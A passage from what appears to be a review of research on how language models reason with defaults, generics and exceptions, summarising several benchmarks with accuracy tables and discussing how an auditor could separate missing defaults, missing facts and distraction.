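Individual models varied widely around this average. Scores fell for 14 of the 18 models, but Yi Chat 34B and two Llama 2 models lost between 33 and 42 points each, and without these three the mean drop is less than 6 points. The other four models improved. The two versions of GPT-4o gained 17 and 5 points, Llama 3.1 70B gained 3.5, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained half a point. The two Llama 2 models had started near 80%. They may have been answering "yes" to nearly everything, in which case any prompt that made them answer "yes" less often would have lowered their scores.

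The explanations show that some wrong answers came from misunderstanding the question. In one case, the premises were that hummingbirds drink nectar, that Henry and Frank are hummingbirds, and that Frank doesn't drink nectar. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote that Henry probably does drink nectar but that this could turn out to be false, and then answered "no". It had drawn the right default conclusion but rejected it for being uncertain, although "defeasibly" means that the conclusion could turn out to be false. In another case, GPT-4 misread "Snerfs are happy" as a claim about all Snerfs, but still gave the expected answer about Snerfs who are also Quandles, a kind that is not happy. Kirkpatrick and Sterken present this as an example of an error, but a program that checked only the final answer would have marked it correct.

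### How much the wording matters

For the pattern about someone else's exception, Kirkpatrick and Sterken also varied the wording of the question. They measured the correlation between the results for each new wording and those for the standard one. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of results rise and fall together, and 0 that one set does not help to predict the other.

| Change to the standard question ("can we defeasibly infer") | Correlation |
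|---|---|
| "can we defeasibly conclude" | 0.99 |
| "can we defeasibly deduce" | 0.99 |
| premises as separate sentences | 0.88 |
| "is it reasonable to conclude" | 0.54 |
| "can we reasonably infer" | 0.47 |
| premises in an if-clause | 0.43 |
| premises in an if-clause, and "is it reasonable to conclude" | −0.05 |

The last wording is probably the closest to how an ordinary user would ask, and the results for it are unrelated to those for the standard question. A ranking of models based on one wording may therefore not hold for another. The correlations don't show which wording produces more correct answers, and they can be low just because nearly every model gives the same answer to one of the versions.

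The order of the premises also affected the results. Code Llama 13B never accepted the inference from "sparrows are birds" and "birds fly" to "sparrows fly" in one order, but got about 80% of such questions right in the other. With GPT-4 Turbo, putting the specific premise first made some results worse.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken used a further change of wording to test whether models tell generics from universal statements. For eight patterns, they compared three versions of each question. In the simplest pattern, the average results over all 28 models were as follows:

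| Premises | Question | Correct answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are cute. Chuck is a cat. | Can we defeasibly infer that Chuck is cute? | yes | 80.5% |
| Cats are cute. Chuck is a cat. | Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | no | 25.1% |
| All cats are cute. Chuck is a cat. | Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | yes | 74.8% |

About 75% of the answers to the second question were therefore "yes", almost the same share as for the third, so the word "all" made almost no difference on average. The models may have read "cats are cute" as "all cats are cute", or they may have ignored the word "deductively". The results don't show which.

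Across models, scores on the first two versions had a correlation of −0.68, so models that did better with "defeasibly" tended to do worse with "deductively". We would expect this if the models differed mainly in how readily they answer "yes". The one pattern with a strong positive correlation (0.90) supports this explanation. Its premises include an explicit statement that the default fails, for instance that Tweety does not fly, so "no" is correct in both versions.

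In four of the eight patterns, models also did badly on the version with "all", answering only 7% to 38% correctly. These scores are weaker evidence of confusion than they seem. In three of the four, "all" makes the premises contradict each other, as when "all dogs have a tail" is paired with a dog that has none. In the fourth, one premise says that an individual may be an exception. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so "yes" is technically correct, but a sensible reader might well say "no".

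### Evidence that strengthens or weakens a conclusion

New information can change how confident we are in a conclusion without overturning it. Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, tested whether models recognise such changes. They generated 94,671 questions from 8,726 generics about animals. In one group of questions, the prompt contains the rule "cats sleep in trees", the premise that a Wumox is a cat, and the conclusion that Wumoxes sleep in trees, followed by one of five kinds of further information. The model has to answer whether this information makes the conclusion more likely, less likely or leaves it unaffected.

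The table shows the accuracy of two of the 12 models. Because of the cost, Allaway and McKeown tested GPT-4 only on questions from 200 of the generics.

| Further information | Expected answer | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopards are cats. Leopards sleep in trees. | more likely | 99.9% | 1.0% |
| Koalas are not cats. Koalas sleep in trees. | more likely | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Cheetahs are cats. Cheetahs do not sleep in trees. | less likely | 94.2% | 77.5% |
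| Dogs are not cats. Dogs do not sleep in trees. | no impact | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Cats sleep in beds. | no impact | 2.1% | 99.8% |

Llama 3 had the best overall F1 score of the 12 models, 0.64 out of 1. The overall score averages the F1 scores for the three answers, each of which combines the share of questions calling for that answer that the model gets right with how often the model is correct when it gives that answer. Llama 3 almost never answered "no impact". This barely affected its accuracy, which was 89%, because only about 9% of the questions call for that answer, but it lowered the highest F1 score the model could reach by about a third. GPT-4 answered "no impact" far more often than the answer key does, and its F1 score was 0.42.

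GPT-4's answers are easier to defend than you would expect from its score. In a ranked model, a Wumox that we know only as a cat sleeps in trees by default, and nothing in the table changes that. The expected answers come instead from psychological research on how convincing people find such arguments. In that research, people found varied evidence more convincing, which is why koalas are supposed to strengthen a conclusion about cats.

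Allaway and McKeown had two language researchers answer 390 of the questions. Their answers matched the expected ones 79% of the time on average. But on questions about a nonsense kind instead of koalas, both researchers rejected the expected answer every time. Counting "no impact" as correct for those questions raised GPT-4's accuracy on them from 0% to 100%. It also lowered Llama 3's overall F1 score to 0.60 and moved Zephyr into first place with 0.70.

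Some of the questions say that the Wumox is a cheetah and then that cheetahs do not sleep in trees. Formal logic does require a change of conclusion here, and eight of the 12 models correctly answered "less likely" to at least 88% of these questions. These models were therefore much better at recognising an exception that directly affects the case than at judging indirect evidence.

The conclusion is always about a nonsense kind, but the further information is about either real kinds, such as cheetahs, or invented ones. On average, models' answers differed little between the two versions, by at most 8 percentage points for any type of question. The gap was larger for GPT-4, which accepted that an exception weakens the conclusion in 60% of cases when the exception was real and 95% when it was invented. Allaway and McKeown take such gaps as a sign that a model may be relying on knowledge of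 the world, but here that knowledge may have helped GPT-4 reason well. Some of the real exceptions, such as "moose that have lost their teeth", give no reason to doubt that other moose have teeth, and the two researchers often disagreed about such questions too.

Some models also seem to have reacted to the word "not". Most models were more likely to give the weakening answer when "not" appeared, but a sentence containing "not" can support the conclusion, as "Koalas are not cats" does. For the model Starling, the correlation was 0.77 under two of the three prompts.

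The results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Llama 3.1 recognised more than 90% of the supporting cases like the leopards with everyday wording ("more likely"), but almost none with logical wording ("strengthens"). Starling recognised at least 98% of exceptions like the cheetahs with the everyday wording, but at most 3% with the logical wording. The overall scores are averages over three prompts, so they don't show these differences.

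### Withdrawing a conclusion during a conversation

Sadhu and colleagues use a program to generate their conversations, which reveal facts one at a time. The program first creates a graph whose nodes are things and properties and whose links mean "is a kind of", "generally has" or "does not have", and then turns the links into sentences. The main test has 900 conversations with 18,390 questions. Since the program can always create new graphs, a model cannot have memorised the answers. Scores hardly changed across 20 newly generated sets.

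A second program works out the correct answer after each new fact. It follows a theory of inheritance that John Horty, Richmond Thomason and David Touretzky published in 1990:

1. Keep only the parts of the graph that connect the subject of the question with the property.
2. Work outwards from the subject. A fact stated directly about the subject overrides anything that it inherits.
3. If two inherited facts conflict, follow the one from the more specific kind.
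4. If neither kind is more specific, answer "unknown".

The last step amounts to the cautious treatment of the Nixon diamond, so a model that boldly picked one side would lose marks.

Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models. In conversations about a single line of kinds and subkinds, GPT-5.1 answered 93% of questions correctly in easy conversations and 70% in hard ones. With branching hierarchies, it scored 97% and 80%. It scored only 64% and 55% in what they call default conversations, which use chains of rules about properties. Its average over all conditions, including questions about whether a fact strengthens or weakens a conclusion, was 72.5%, compared with 78.3% for the much smaller open model Gemma 4 12B and 46.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Models that reasoned at length before answering generally did best.

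The main finding concerns questions that the model previously answered "yes". That answer remains correct after a confirming fact, but the model has to change it after a disconfirming one.

| Model | Default, confirming | Default, disconfirming | Inheritance, confirming | Inheritance, disconfirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 95.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
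| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 91.8% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning at length | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.3% | 90.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 93.5% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 89.9% | 53.5% |

Sadhu and colleagues call the gap confirmation bias. The gap is real, but the evidence doesn't establish that confirmation bias explains it. A model that always answered "yes", or that repeated its last answer, would show the largest possible gap without weighing any evidence. Cases in which a model has answered "no" and is then given information that restores the conclusion would help to tell these explanations apart, but the analysis leaves them out.

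Part of the gap may also come from the choice between "no" and "unknown". Suppose that a Kitylu is a tool, that tools are generally made of titanium, and that titanium things are generally heavy. If we then learn that this Kitylu is not made of titanium, we lose our reason to think that it is heavy without gaining a reason to think that it is light, so "unknown" would be a sensible answer. Sadhu and colleagues, however, describe the correct response to a disconfirming fact as a change from "yes" to "no".

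The instructions for the inheritance conversations tell the model to answer "no" when something blocks inheritance, but those for the default conversations do not define "no". This could explain why GPT-5-mini handled 99.7% of disconfirming facts correctly in the inheritance conversations and only 20.3% in the default conversations. In the default conversations, GPT-5-mini ended with its original answer in only 2% of the cases where the correct answer had changed, so many of its errors were probably "unknown". GPT-5.1 ended with its original answer in 43% of such cases, so much of its error looks like a failure to revise its answer.

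After each fact in the default conversations, the model also had to say whether it strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini classified 95% of the disconfirming facts as weakening, but gave the right answer about the conclusion only 20% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85% and 15%. Sadhu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the models recognise that the evidence counts against the conclusion but keep it anyway. Some of both models' apparent failures to withdraw the conclusion could again be answers of "unknown", which Llama 3.1 70B gave often.

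Whether models recognised that a fact weakened the conclusion also depended on the order of the questions. Sadhu and colleagues asked six models about the effect of the fact before asking about the conclusion. Gemma 4 31B recognised 26% of disconfirming facts as weakening, down from 97% in the original order, and Qwen3-32B recognised 41%, down from 80%. In the original order, these models had apparently inferred the effect from their own answer about the conclusion. The gap between confirming and disconfirming facts stayed about the same or grew, so it does not depend on asking about the conclusion first. GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, the two most striking cases of "knowing but keeping", were not among the six models.

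Reasoning at length reduced the gap in Qwen3-32B's default conversations from 67 percentage points to less than 1. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, and it still had a gap of 67 points.

A model should also keep its answer when a new fact is irrelevant. In the easy branching hierarchies, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of the facts about other branches, and GPT-5.1 after about 1%. A test that included only irrelevant facts would therefore have made GPT-5.1 look almost perfect, even though it was poor at acting on relevant ones.

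Replacing the invented names with real ones, and changing nothing else, barely affected the results of seven models in the default conversations. In the branching hierarchies, however, all seven improved, and Gemma 4 12B rose from 66% to 90%. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that models do not use real names as a shortcut. The consistent improvement in the branching hierarchies makes this less certain, since familiar names may help a model keep track of which kind belongs where.

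### Newer models and harder tasks

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 1,440 problems in formal argumentation. In this approach, a program builds arguments from premises and rules, works out which arguments defeat others, and accepts the claims whose arguments survive. In some of the 12 tasks, the model has to say which claims are accepted or what changes after an update. In others, it has to add something that overturns or rescues a claim.

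The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the problems with high reasoning effort and 61.5% with low effort. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45.0%, and no other model outside the Gemini family reached 40%. A problem counts as solved only if every part of the answer is right. On problems that asked for the status of several claims, DeepSeek received about 90% of the partial credit but got the whole answer right only 34% of the time.

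More reasoning effort usually helped, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at a medium setting. Together with the results for Qwen3-32B, this suggests that the losses under step-by-step prompting were mostly due to the use of older models and to how the questions used the word "defeasibly". Deveci and colleagues did not test Anthropic's models or OpenAI's proprietary ones, and no experiment of this kind appears to have covered the strongest models of late 2026 yet.

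The choice of logic also matters here. When two arguments clash, the stronger one wins, and Deveci and colleagues compared strength either by the arguments' last defeasible rules or by their weakest parts. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of problems under the last-rule method and 71.8% under the weakest-part method, but the two sets contained different problems, so the method may not explain the whole gap. When a small model, Qwen3.5 4B, was given 60 problems from the weakest-part set with each method, it solved 26.7% with the last-rule method and 16.7% with the weakest-part method.

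A model that does well on one of these tests may not do well on another. Across 12 model configurations, rankings on Deveci and colleagues' problems and on Allaway and McKeown's questions correlated at −0.38. With so few configurations, this could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that both tests measure a single ability. Similarly, training Qwen3.5 4B on freshly generated argumentation problems raised its score on new ones from 20.4% to 53.3%, while its accuracy on Allaway and McKeown's questions stayed at 70%. Its scores on two other tests that state their rules and exceptions explicitly rose by 1 to 2 points.

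In the experiments so far, the prompt supplies the exceptions along with the rules. *ABD* (2026) has the model find the exceptions itself. The model receives a default that holds for everything not "abnormal" and several small sets of facts that conflict with that default, and it has to write a formula that defines "abnormal". In an invented example, the default is that birds fly, and the facts include a penguin and a bird with a broken wing, neither of which flies. A good formula would be "x is a penguin or x has a broken wing".

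A program checks whether the formula removes every conflict. Declaring every bird abnormal would pass this check, so formulas that create fewer exceptions score better. In some versions, some of the facts are missing, and the program counts the exceptions after filling the gaps in either the most or the least favourable way. The stronger models usually found a formula that worked, but they often marked more exceptions than necessary, and their formulas sometimes failed on new sets of facts. An auditor looking for the exceptions to a model's tacit default has a similar task, but must also find the default.

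## Experiments on rules the model brings to the prompt

To find a tacit default, an experimenter has to mention a kind without stating the rule and see which properties the model attributes to it, because a prompt that states "birds fly" cannot show whether the model would have assumed it anyway. The results are harder to interpret than those of tests with stated rules. An unexpected answer may mean that the model lacks the default, that it lacks a fact it needs to apply the default, or that other words in the prompt distracted it.

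### Properties that people take for granted

Someone who mentions a bear does not have to add that it has teeth and claws. In 1978, the linguist Ellen Prince called such background beliefs "stereotypic tacit assumptions". *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions* (Weir, Poliak and Van Durme, 2020) tested whether language models had learned them from text.

The material came from a survey in which people listed properties of 638 everyday things. For 266 of these things, the researchers wrote a sentence that left the name blank and gave the property people had listed most often, such as "A ___ has fur". They then added the next most common properties one at a time, up to ten. They tested two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, early language models that fill in a missing word using the text on both sides of it.

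The larger RoBERTa model predicted "dog", "cat" and "fox" when given only "has fur". When the sentence also described the animal as big and brown, with claws and teeth, and living in woods, the model's first prediction was "bear". Weir and colleagues scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the right word's rank, so a right word in second place scores 1/2. The larger RoBERTa model scored 0.23 with one property, and the four models scored between about 0.5 and 0.85 with ten.

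Weir and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, with prompts such as "Everyone knows that a bear has ___". People had most often listed fur, claws and teeth. The larger RoBERTa model's top five answers were "teeth" (36%), "claws" (18%), "eyes", "ears" and "horns", and did not include "fur". This model scored 0.50 for "made of", 0.32 for "has" and 0.19 for "is", where 1 means that all the people's answers rank above every other word. The other models mostly did worse, and both BERT models predicted that nearly everything was made of wood.

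The models thus seemed much better at identifying a thing from its properties than at giving the properties of a named thing. The two scores use different scales, so it is unclear how large the gap is. Part of the gap also comes from the test, because ten clues narrow down an answer more than one noun does, and because "a bear has eyes" counted as an error if nobody had listed eyes. The larger RoBERTa model lost nearly all of its score for "has" when the prompt left out "everyone knows that", perhaps because "a bear has" can also continue with a verb, as in "has arrived".

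The asymmetry matters because only one direction concerns defaults. Guessing "bear" from "has fur and claws" depends on cue validity, or how strongly the properties indicate the kind. The default "bears normally have fur" is about what to expect once we know that something is a bear, and the models did worse in this direction. A model could therefore be excellent at identifying animals from their properties and still have few stable defaults about them.

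A list of properties that people volunteer is also a poor standard for testing defaults, because people leave out what is most obvious. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) report in *COMPS* that people in the survey Weir and colleagues used listed "can breathe" for only 6 of 152 animals. For their own test, Misra and colleagues used a version of the list with such gaps filled in by hand, which covers 521 things and 3,645 properties.

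### Extending a property to a new subkind

*COMPS* consists of 49,280 pairs of sentences that differ in one noun, such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". A model is correct if it gives "can fly" a higher probability after "a robin" than after "a penguin". The scored words are the same in both sentences, so their length and frequency cannot bias the comparison, as they can when comparing "fly" with "do not fly". However, the test shows only that the model gives flying a higher probability for robins than for penguins. A model that treats both birds as able to fly, or neither, could still pass, so a correct answer does not establish that the model has the default "robins fly".

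Misra and colleagues tested inheritance by introducing a new subkind with an invented name. They then added a second invented subkind as a distractor. The table shows the average accuracy of 22 models on sentences about animals. Guessing would give 50%.

| Version | Text before "can fly" (correct / incorrect) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds | A robin / A penguin | 67.1% |
| New subkind | A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug / A wug is a penguin. Therefore, a wug | 68.9% |
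| Distractor first | A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug / a dax | 59.2% |
| Distractor last | A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a wug / a dax | 47.2% |

The new name alone did not lower accuracy, but the distractor did, especially when it came just before the conclusion. Among models that generate text from left to right, accuracy fell more for the larger ones. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and was the largest of the 22 models, fell to about 24% with the distractor last. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so GPT-J must have been systematically attributing the property to the creature introduced last. On a smaller sample, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models also scored below chance with the distractor last, although the largest of them got about 90% right without a distractor.

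Some of the correct answers were accidental. A model that wrongly preferred "a penguin can fly" to "a robin can fly" could not properly infer that a wug can fly because it is a robin. Yet models still got the new-subkind version right for 41% of the pairs that they had got wrong with known kinds. Misra and colleagues therefore also analyzed separately the pairs for which the model had shown that it knew the underlying fact. The distractor reduced accuracy by a similar amount on those pairs, so missing facts did not cause the drop.

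These failures depended heavily on how the experimenters presented the task. *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald, 2024) tested 12 models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on the distractor sentences. Without worked examples, average accuracy was still about 50%, even with instructions. With instructions and up to six examples, most models did about as well on the invented subkinds as on the known kinds.

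A model can also learn the wrong rule from examples, for instance that the first creature mentioned is always the right answer. Misra and colleagues tested for this by giving examples in which the correct creature always came first or always last, then reversing its position in the test. Most models handled the reversal with the original sentences. But when the prompt asked "Which one of them has a flat tail?", so that the answer was the name of a creature, several models chose by position and scored below chance after the reversal. Versions trained to follow instructions did better, though OLMo-7B-Instruct tended to choose the first creature whatever the examples showed.

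Researchers still use these sentence pairs. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) includes them among its tests of models that learn from limited data, and *XCOMPS* (2025) is a multilingual version. But a low score on the distractor sentences is weak evidence that a model lacks a default, since a few examples were often enough to raise the score.

### Typical and untypical members

The *COMPS* sentences treat inheritance as all or nothing, because a wug either is a robin or isn't. But in experiments by the psychologist Steven Sloman in 1998, people extended a new property of birds more readily to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both were birds.

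Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, found the same tendency in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that penguins are daxable?" The property is invented, so the model cannot have learned which birds have it. The prompt doesn't state that penguins are birds, so the model has to supply that fact. Half of the questions were about things outside the category, such as bees or cabinets.

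The models mostly followed category membership, preferring "yes" for members and "no" for non-members in 79% to 90% of cases. They also preferred "no" at least 83% of the time when the question was about a different invented property, so they were not just favoring "yes" on every question. But their probability of "yes" also rose with similarity to the category, with a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7 when similarity was based on human judgments. By that measure, bees are more similar to birds in general than penguins are.

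An untypical member can therefore be less likely to inherit a property even though nothing marks it as an exception. This resembles Lehmann's prototypical reading of "birds fly", on which a penguin is not a typical bird and so can't be assumed by default to have wings, except that in the models the effect is a matter of degree. A lower probability of "yes" for penguins therefore doesn't show an auditor that the model has learned of an exception. Asking about an invented property gives a baseline. If "yes" is much less likely for "can penguins fly?" than for "are penguins daxable?", the difference probably comes from what the model has learned about penguins.

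### Training a model on invented kinds

In tests about real animals, the experimenter doesn't know which sentences the model saw during training. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Latent Taxonomies* by controlling part of the training text.

They continued training partly trained models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, mixing in sentences about eight invented entities. The entities formed a family tree. Each pair of close relatives shared some properties, and each group of four shared others. The text gave the entities' properties but never described the tree. One entity also had an extra property that the text never mentioned for its closest relative.

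After this training, the models assigned a higher probability to the close relative having the extra property than to it having comparable properties of more distant entities. This difference disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues left out the shared properties, which were the only evidence of how the entities were related. The models had thus learned to extend properties within a group just by predicting the next word, and could not have been recalling a fact.

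Larger models trained on the same text extended the property less strongly. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can quickly memorise each fact separately and so has less need to group the entities. In line with this, the larger Pythia models memorised the facts faster but were slower to generalise from them. The tendency to extend the property also faded once the training text no longer included the invented sentences, and a prompt that implied a different grouping could override the learned one. An auditor who gives the model a list of examples may therefore change the default the test is meant to measure.

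The experiment is good evidence about how such expectations can arise, but it covers only part of default reasoning. The invented tree had no exceptions, so the experiment could not test whether a model withdraws a conclusion. It also compared two properties of the same entity, and did not test whether the model assigned a higher probability to the entity having the extra property than to its lacking it.

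### From "birds fly" to "all birds fly"

People often accept a false statement with "all" when the corresponding generic is true. In one set of experiments, they accepted "all ducks lay eggs" about half the time. They still accepted it on almost 20% of trials when they had just judged that male ducks don't lay eggs. *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024) tests for the same effect in GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model.

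GPT-3 wrote the large number of exceptions this required. In one prompt, it was told that birds can generally fly but some cannot, and was asked to list those that cannot. In another, it was asked for circumstances in which a bird cannot fly, such as having a broken wing. After automatic filtering, about 370,000 examples and exceptions remained for 16,655 generics. People checked a sample and found about 94% of the exceptions of this type valid.

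Allaway and colleagues asked models to name the five best quantifiers for the blank in sentences such as "___ birds can fly", and counted any list that included "all" or "every" as overgeneralization. The share of generics that a model overgeneralized ranged from under 10% to over 90%, depending on the model. Mentioning an exception first reduced overgeneralization in GPT-4 but increased it in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. This measure counts too much as overgeneralization, because a model could put "most" first and "all" fifth and still qualify, and English has few quantifiers to choose from. Comparing the probabilities a model gives each quantifier is more informative.

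The other test gives clearer evidence. For 1,000 generics, Allaway and colleagues asked in separate yes-or-no prompts whether the statement with "all" was true and whether an exception was true. A model that accepts both "all birds can fly" and "penguins cannot fly" has the relevant fact and overgeneralizes anyway, whereas a model that accepts only the first may lack the fact about penguins. The two GPT models in this test rejected "all" and accepted the exception about 71% of the time. They accepted both statements for roughly a quarter of the generics, and missing knowledge could explain only about 2% of their answers. Llama 2 rejected both statements 40% of the time, so it may have misinterpreted the task.

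To test inference rather than agreement with a sentence such as "all birds can fly", Allaway and colleagues gave models premises such as "Sheep have horns" and "A Yeb is a sheep", and asked whether it logically follows that a Yeb has horns. They stated the generic so that a model could not fail just because it did not know that sheep have horns. The default is therefore stated in the prompt, but the test also shows how mentioning an exception affects the answer. Half of the questions included a further premise that sheep whose horns have been removed for safety reasons do not have horns, though nothing suggested that a Yeb was such a sheep.

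| Share of "yes" answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A Yeb has horns", no exception mentioned | 88.5% | 94.4% | 98.5% |
| "A Yeb has horns", exception mentioned | 11.6% | 16.4% | 72.7% |
| "A Yeb does not have horns", no exception mentioned | 10.7% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| "A Yeb does not have horns", exception mentioned | 58.2% | 44.7% | 3.7% |

The second row is ambiguous because the question asked what "logically follows". Neither conclusion strictly follows from a generic, so a model that answered "no" may have been reasoning correctly. Allaway and colleagues also count "no" to the negative conclusion as a sign that the model expects the Yeb to have horns. By that measure, a model that answered "no" to everything would appear to draw the inference half the time.

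The last row does not have this problem, because "A Yeb does not have horns" follows neither strictly nor by default. GPT-3.5 Turbo still accepted it more than half the time. The exception led the model to reverse its conclusion about an animal the exception did not apply to, rather than just making the model more cautious.

Allaway and colleagues suggest that the models may have treated the exception as a hint, because speakers normally mention things for a reason. People sometimes react similarly, and the number and choice of exceptions influence whether they apply a default to a new case. But the models may also have responded to the words "do not have horns", which closely match the negative conclusion. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, because it did not include an irrelevant sentence of similar length and form. Kirkpatrick and Sterken later tested several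 kinds of irrelevant information and separated irrelevant facts from irrelevant defaults, but they stated the rules in the prompt.

### Whether a generic survives an exception

Leidinger and colleagues included irrelevant sentences when they asked seven models whether generics were true. Their everyday set has about 650 generics and 19,000 sentences to add to them. Their abstract set has 260 pairs, such as "Birds have property P" with "Eagles do not have property P". In each conversation, the model's answer to the generic was "yes", and the user then added a sentence and repeated the question.

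The added sentence was an exception to the generic, an instantiation of it, or an exception or instantiation borrowed from a different generic. For "Birds fly", a borrowed sentence might be "Hoes can be used to cut grass". This is a good control because borrowed exceptions usually contain a negation, as real ones do, so a model that reacts only to the word "not" should react to both.

Agreement fell after every kind of added sentence. On the abstract set, exceptions reduced it to zero in Llama 2, Mixtral, Starling and WizardLM. Unrelated sentences also reduced it, to below 20%, in those four models and in Zephyr. Mixtral's agreement fell below 10% even after supporting examples. Only OpenHermes stayed above 85% after unrelated sentences on both sets.

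The zeros fit a classical reasoner better than the human-like one Leidinger and colleagues see in these results, because people still accept a generic after hearing of an exception. A ranked model also predicts no change in agreement. In such a model, "Birds fly" holds as long as the most normal birds fly, and flightless penguins are not among them.

The models' behaviour is nonmonotonic only in the sense that they stopped answering "yes" when given more information. That description also covers cases where the added information was irrelevant, such as a sentence about hoes.

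The zeros on the abstract set are also hard to interpret because nobody can know whether birds have "property P". The prompt template supplied the first "yes", and the only evidence the model then received was that eagles lack the property. A person might reasonably answer "I can't tell", but the prompt allowed only "yes" or "no".

Some of the exceptions in the everyday set were doubtful. They came from an earlier system by Allaway and others, which could treat "birds cannot fly above 20,000 feet" as an exception to "birds can fly". When people later checked a sample of that system's highest-ranked exceptions, they accepted only about 71%. Some of the fall after "exceptions" may therefore have been caused by sentences that should have made no difference.

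Another problem is that Leidinger and colleagues kept only the everyday generics that each model had accepted, so agreement started at 100% and could only fall. If a model's answers are somewhat unstable, any added text will change some of them, and every change will look like lost agreement. Results for the generics that the models had first rejected support this explanation, because agreement started at zero and rose after every kind of added sentence, including exceptions. "Penguins don't fly" is not a reason to start believing that birds fly, so instability probably caused much of the change in both directions.

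OpenHermes showed the clearest sign of sensitivity to exceptions. For the abstract generics about birds and mammals, it kept agreeing after every supporting or unrelated sentence but stopped agreeing after exceptions, so distraction cannot explain the pattern. But the model gave up a general statement because of a single exception, which the paper attributes to classical reasoners.

All seven models are from 2023. Irrelevant facts hardly ever changed GPT-5.1's answers in the easier of the newer conversation tests by Sadhu and colleagues, so distraction is probably a much smaller problem in strong current models. But Sadhu and colleagues gave the model the rules, so their results do not show how firmly a current model holds the generics it brings to a conversation.

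### Separating missing defaults, missing facts and distraction

If a model says a penguin called Tweety can fly, it may not know that penguins are flightless, or it may know this and fail to use it. The simplest check is to ask about penguins in a separate conversation and count only cases where the model knows the fact, as in *COMPS* and the questions about "all". Because answers vary, the auditor should use one set of answers to select the cases and a fresh set, with different wordings, to measure the default. Otherwise the selection can produce the same one-sided changes as in the study by Leidinger and colleagues.

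The auditor can also state the exception in the prompt. If the model answers correctly once told that penguins cannot fly, it probably lacked that fact or had not retrieved it. If it still answers that Tweety flies, it is failing to apply the exception. The prompt must not include "birds fly", because that would turn the tacit default into a stated one. Training a model on invented kinds gives the most control over what it has learned, but an auditor with access only to a finished chatbot cannot do this.

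The auditor needs to try several additions to the same prompt to tell whether a model changes its answer because of an exception or because the added text distracts it. The table assumes that the model answers "yes" when told only that Tweety is a bird and asked whether Tweety flies. It shows how four kinds of model would answer after one more sentence.

| Added sentence | Uses exceptions correctly | Gives up the rule at any exception | Distracted by any added text | Does not know that penguins are flightless |
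|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweety is a penguin. | no | no | often changes | yes |
| Penguins cannot fly. | yes | no or unknown | often changes | yes |
| Tweety is an owl. | yes | yes | often changes | yes |
| Lions have manes. | yes | yes | often changes | yes |

A test with only the first row could not distinguish the first three models. The second row separates a model that uses exceptions correctly from one that treats "birds fly" as "all birds fly". The last two rows show whether a model gets distracted.

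With repeated samples, the auditor can also measure how much of a change is due to the exception itself. Let E be the exception and N a neutral sentence of similar length and form. The effect of the exception is

p(flies | bird, N) − p(flies | bird, E)

Suppose a model answers "yes" 96% of the time with no added sentence, 70% after a neutral sentence and 65% after an exception. The total fall is 31 percentage points, but only 5 of them are due to the exception. If the figures were 96%, 94% and 4%, the exception would account for 90 of the 92 points.

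Neutral additions should also resemble exceptions in their grammar, which is easy to arrange in descriptions of things. *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (2025) collects about 12,300 items, each pairing a property with a phrase that combines two concepts. A rotten apple is no longer crisp, while an apple on a toothpick is still red. The prompt states neither the default about apples nor the exception, so the model has to supply both. An auditor could ask whether a rotten apple is crisp and whether an apple on a toothpick is crisp, since only "rotten" should change the answer.

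Most of the experiments here use short sentences about animals and everyday objects, which are not typical of the generics people write. For *MGEN*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2025) collected more than 3 million generics from websites and academic papers. These generics averaged nearly 17 words, and their most common content word was "people". Leidinger and colleagues left out generics about demographic groups over concerns about social bias, and Allaway and colleagues ran their tests on generics about animals. The results therefore show little about a model's defaults about people, which are often the ones an auditor most wants to find.

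## Ratings and word probabilities as measures of a model's generalizations

Most of the experiments so far test what a model concludes about a particular bird, sheep or Wumox. An auditor can also measure how a model responds to a general statement, such as "mosquitoes carry malaria", either by asking the model to rate it or by reading the probability the model assigns to its words. Both methods are practical to run on thousands of statements, but neither directly shows what the model would infer about a particular mosquito.

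### How the two measures work

Abassy and colleagues used a short prompt to ask the model how acceptable a sentence was, on a scale from −3 ("definitely reject") to +3 ("definitely accept"), and told it to reply with only a number.

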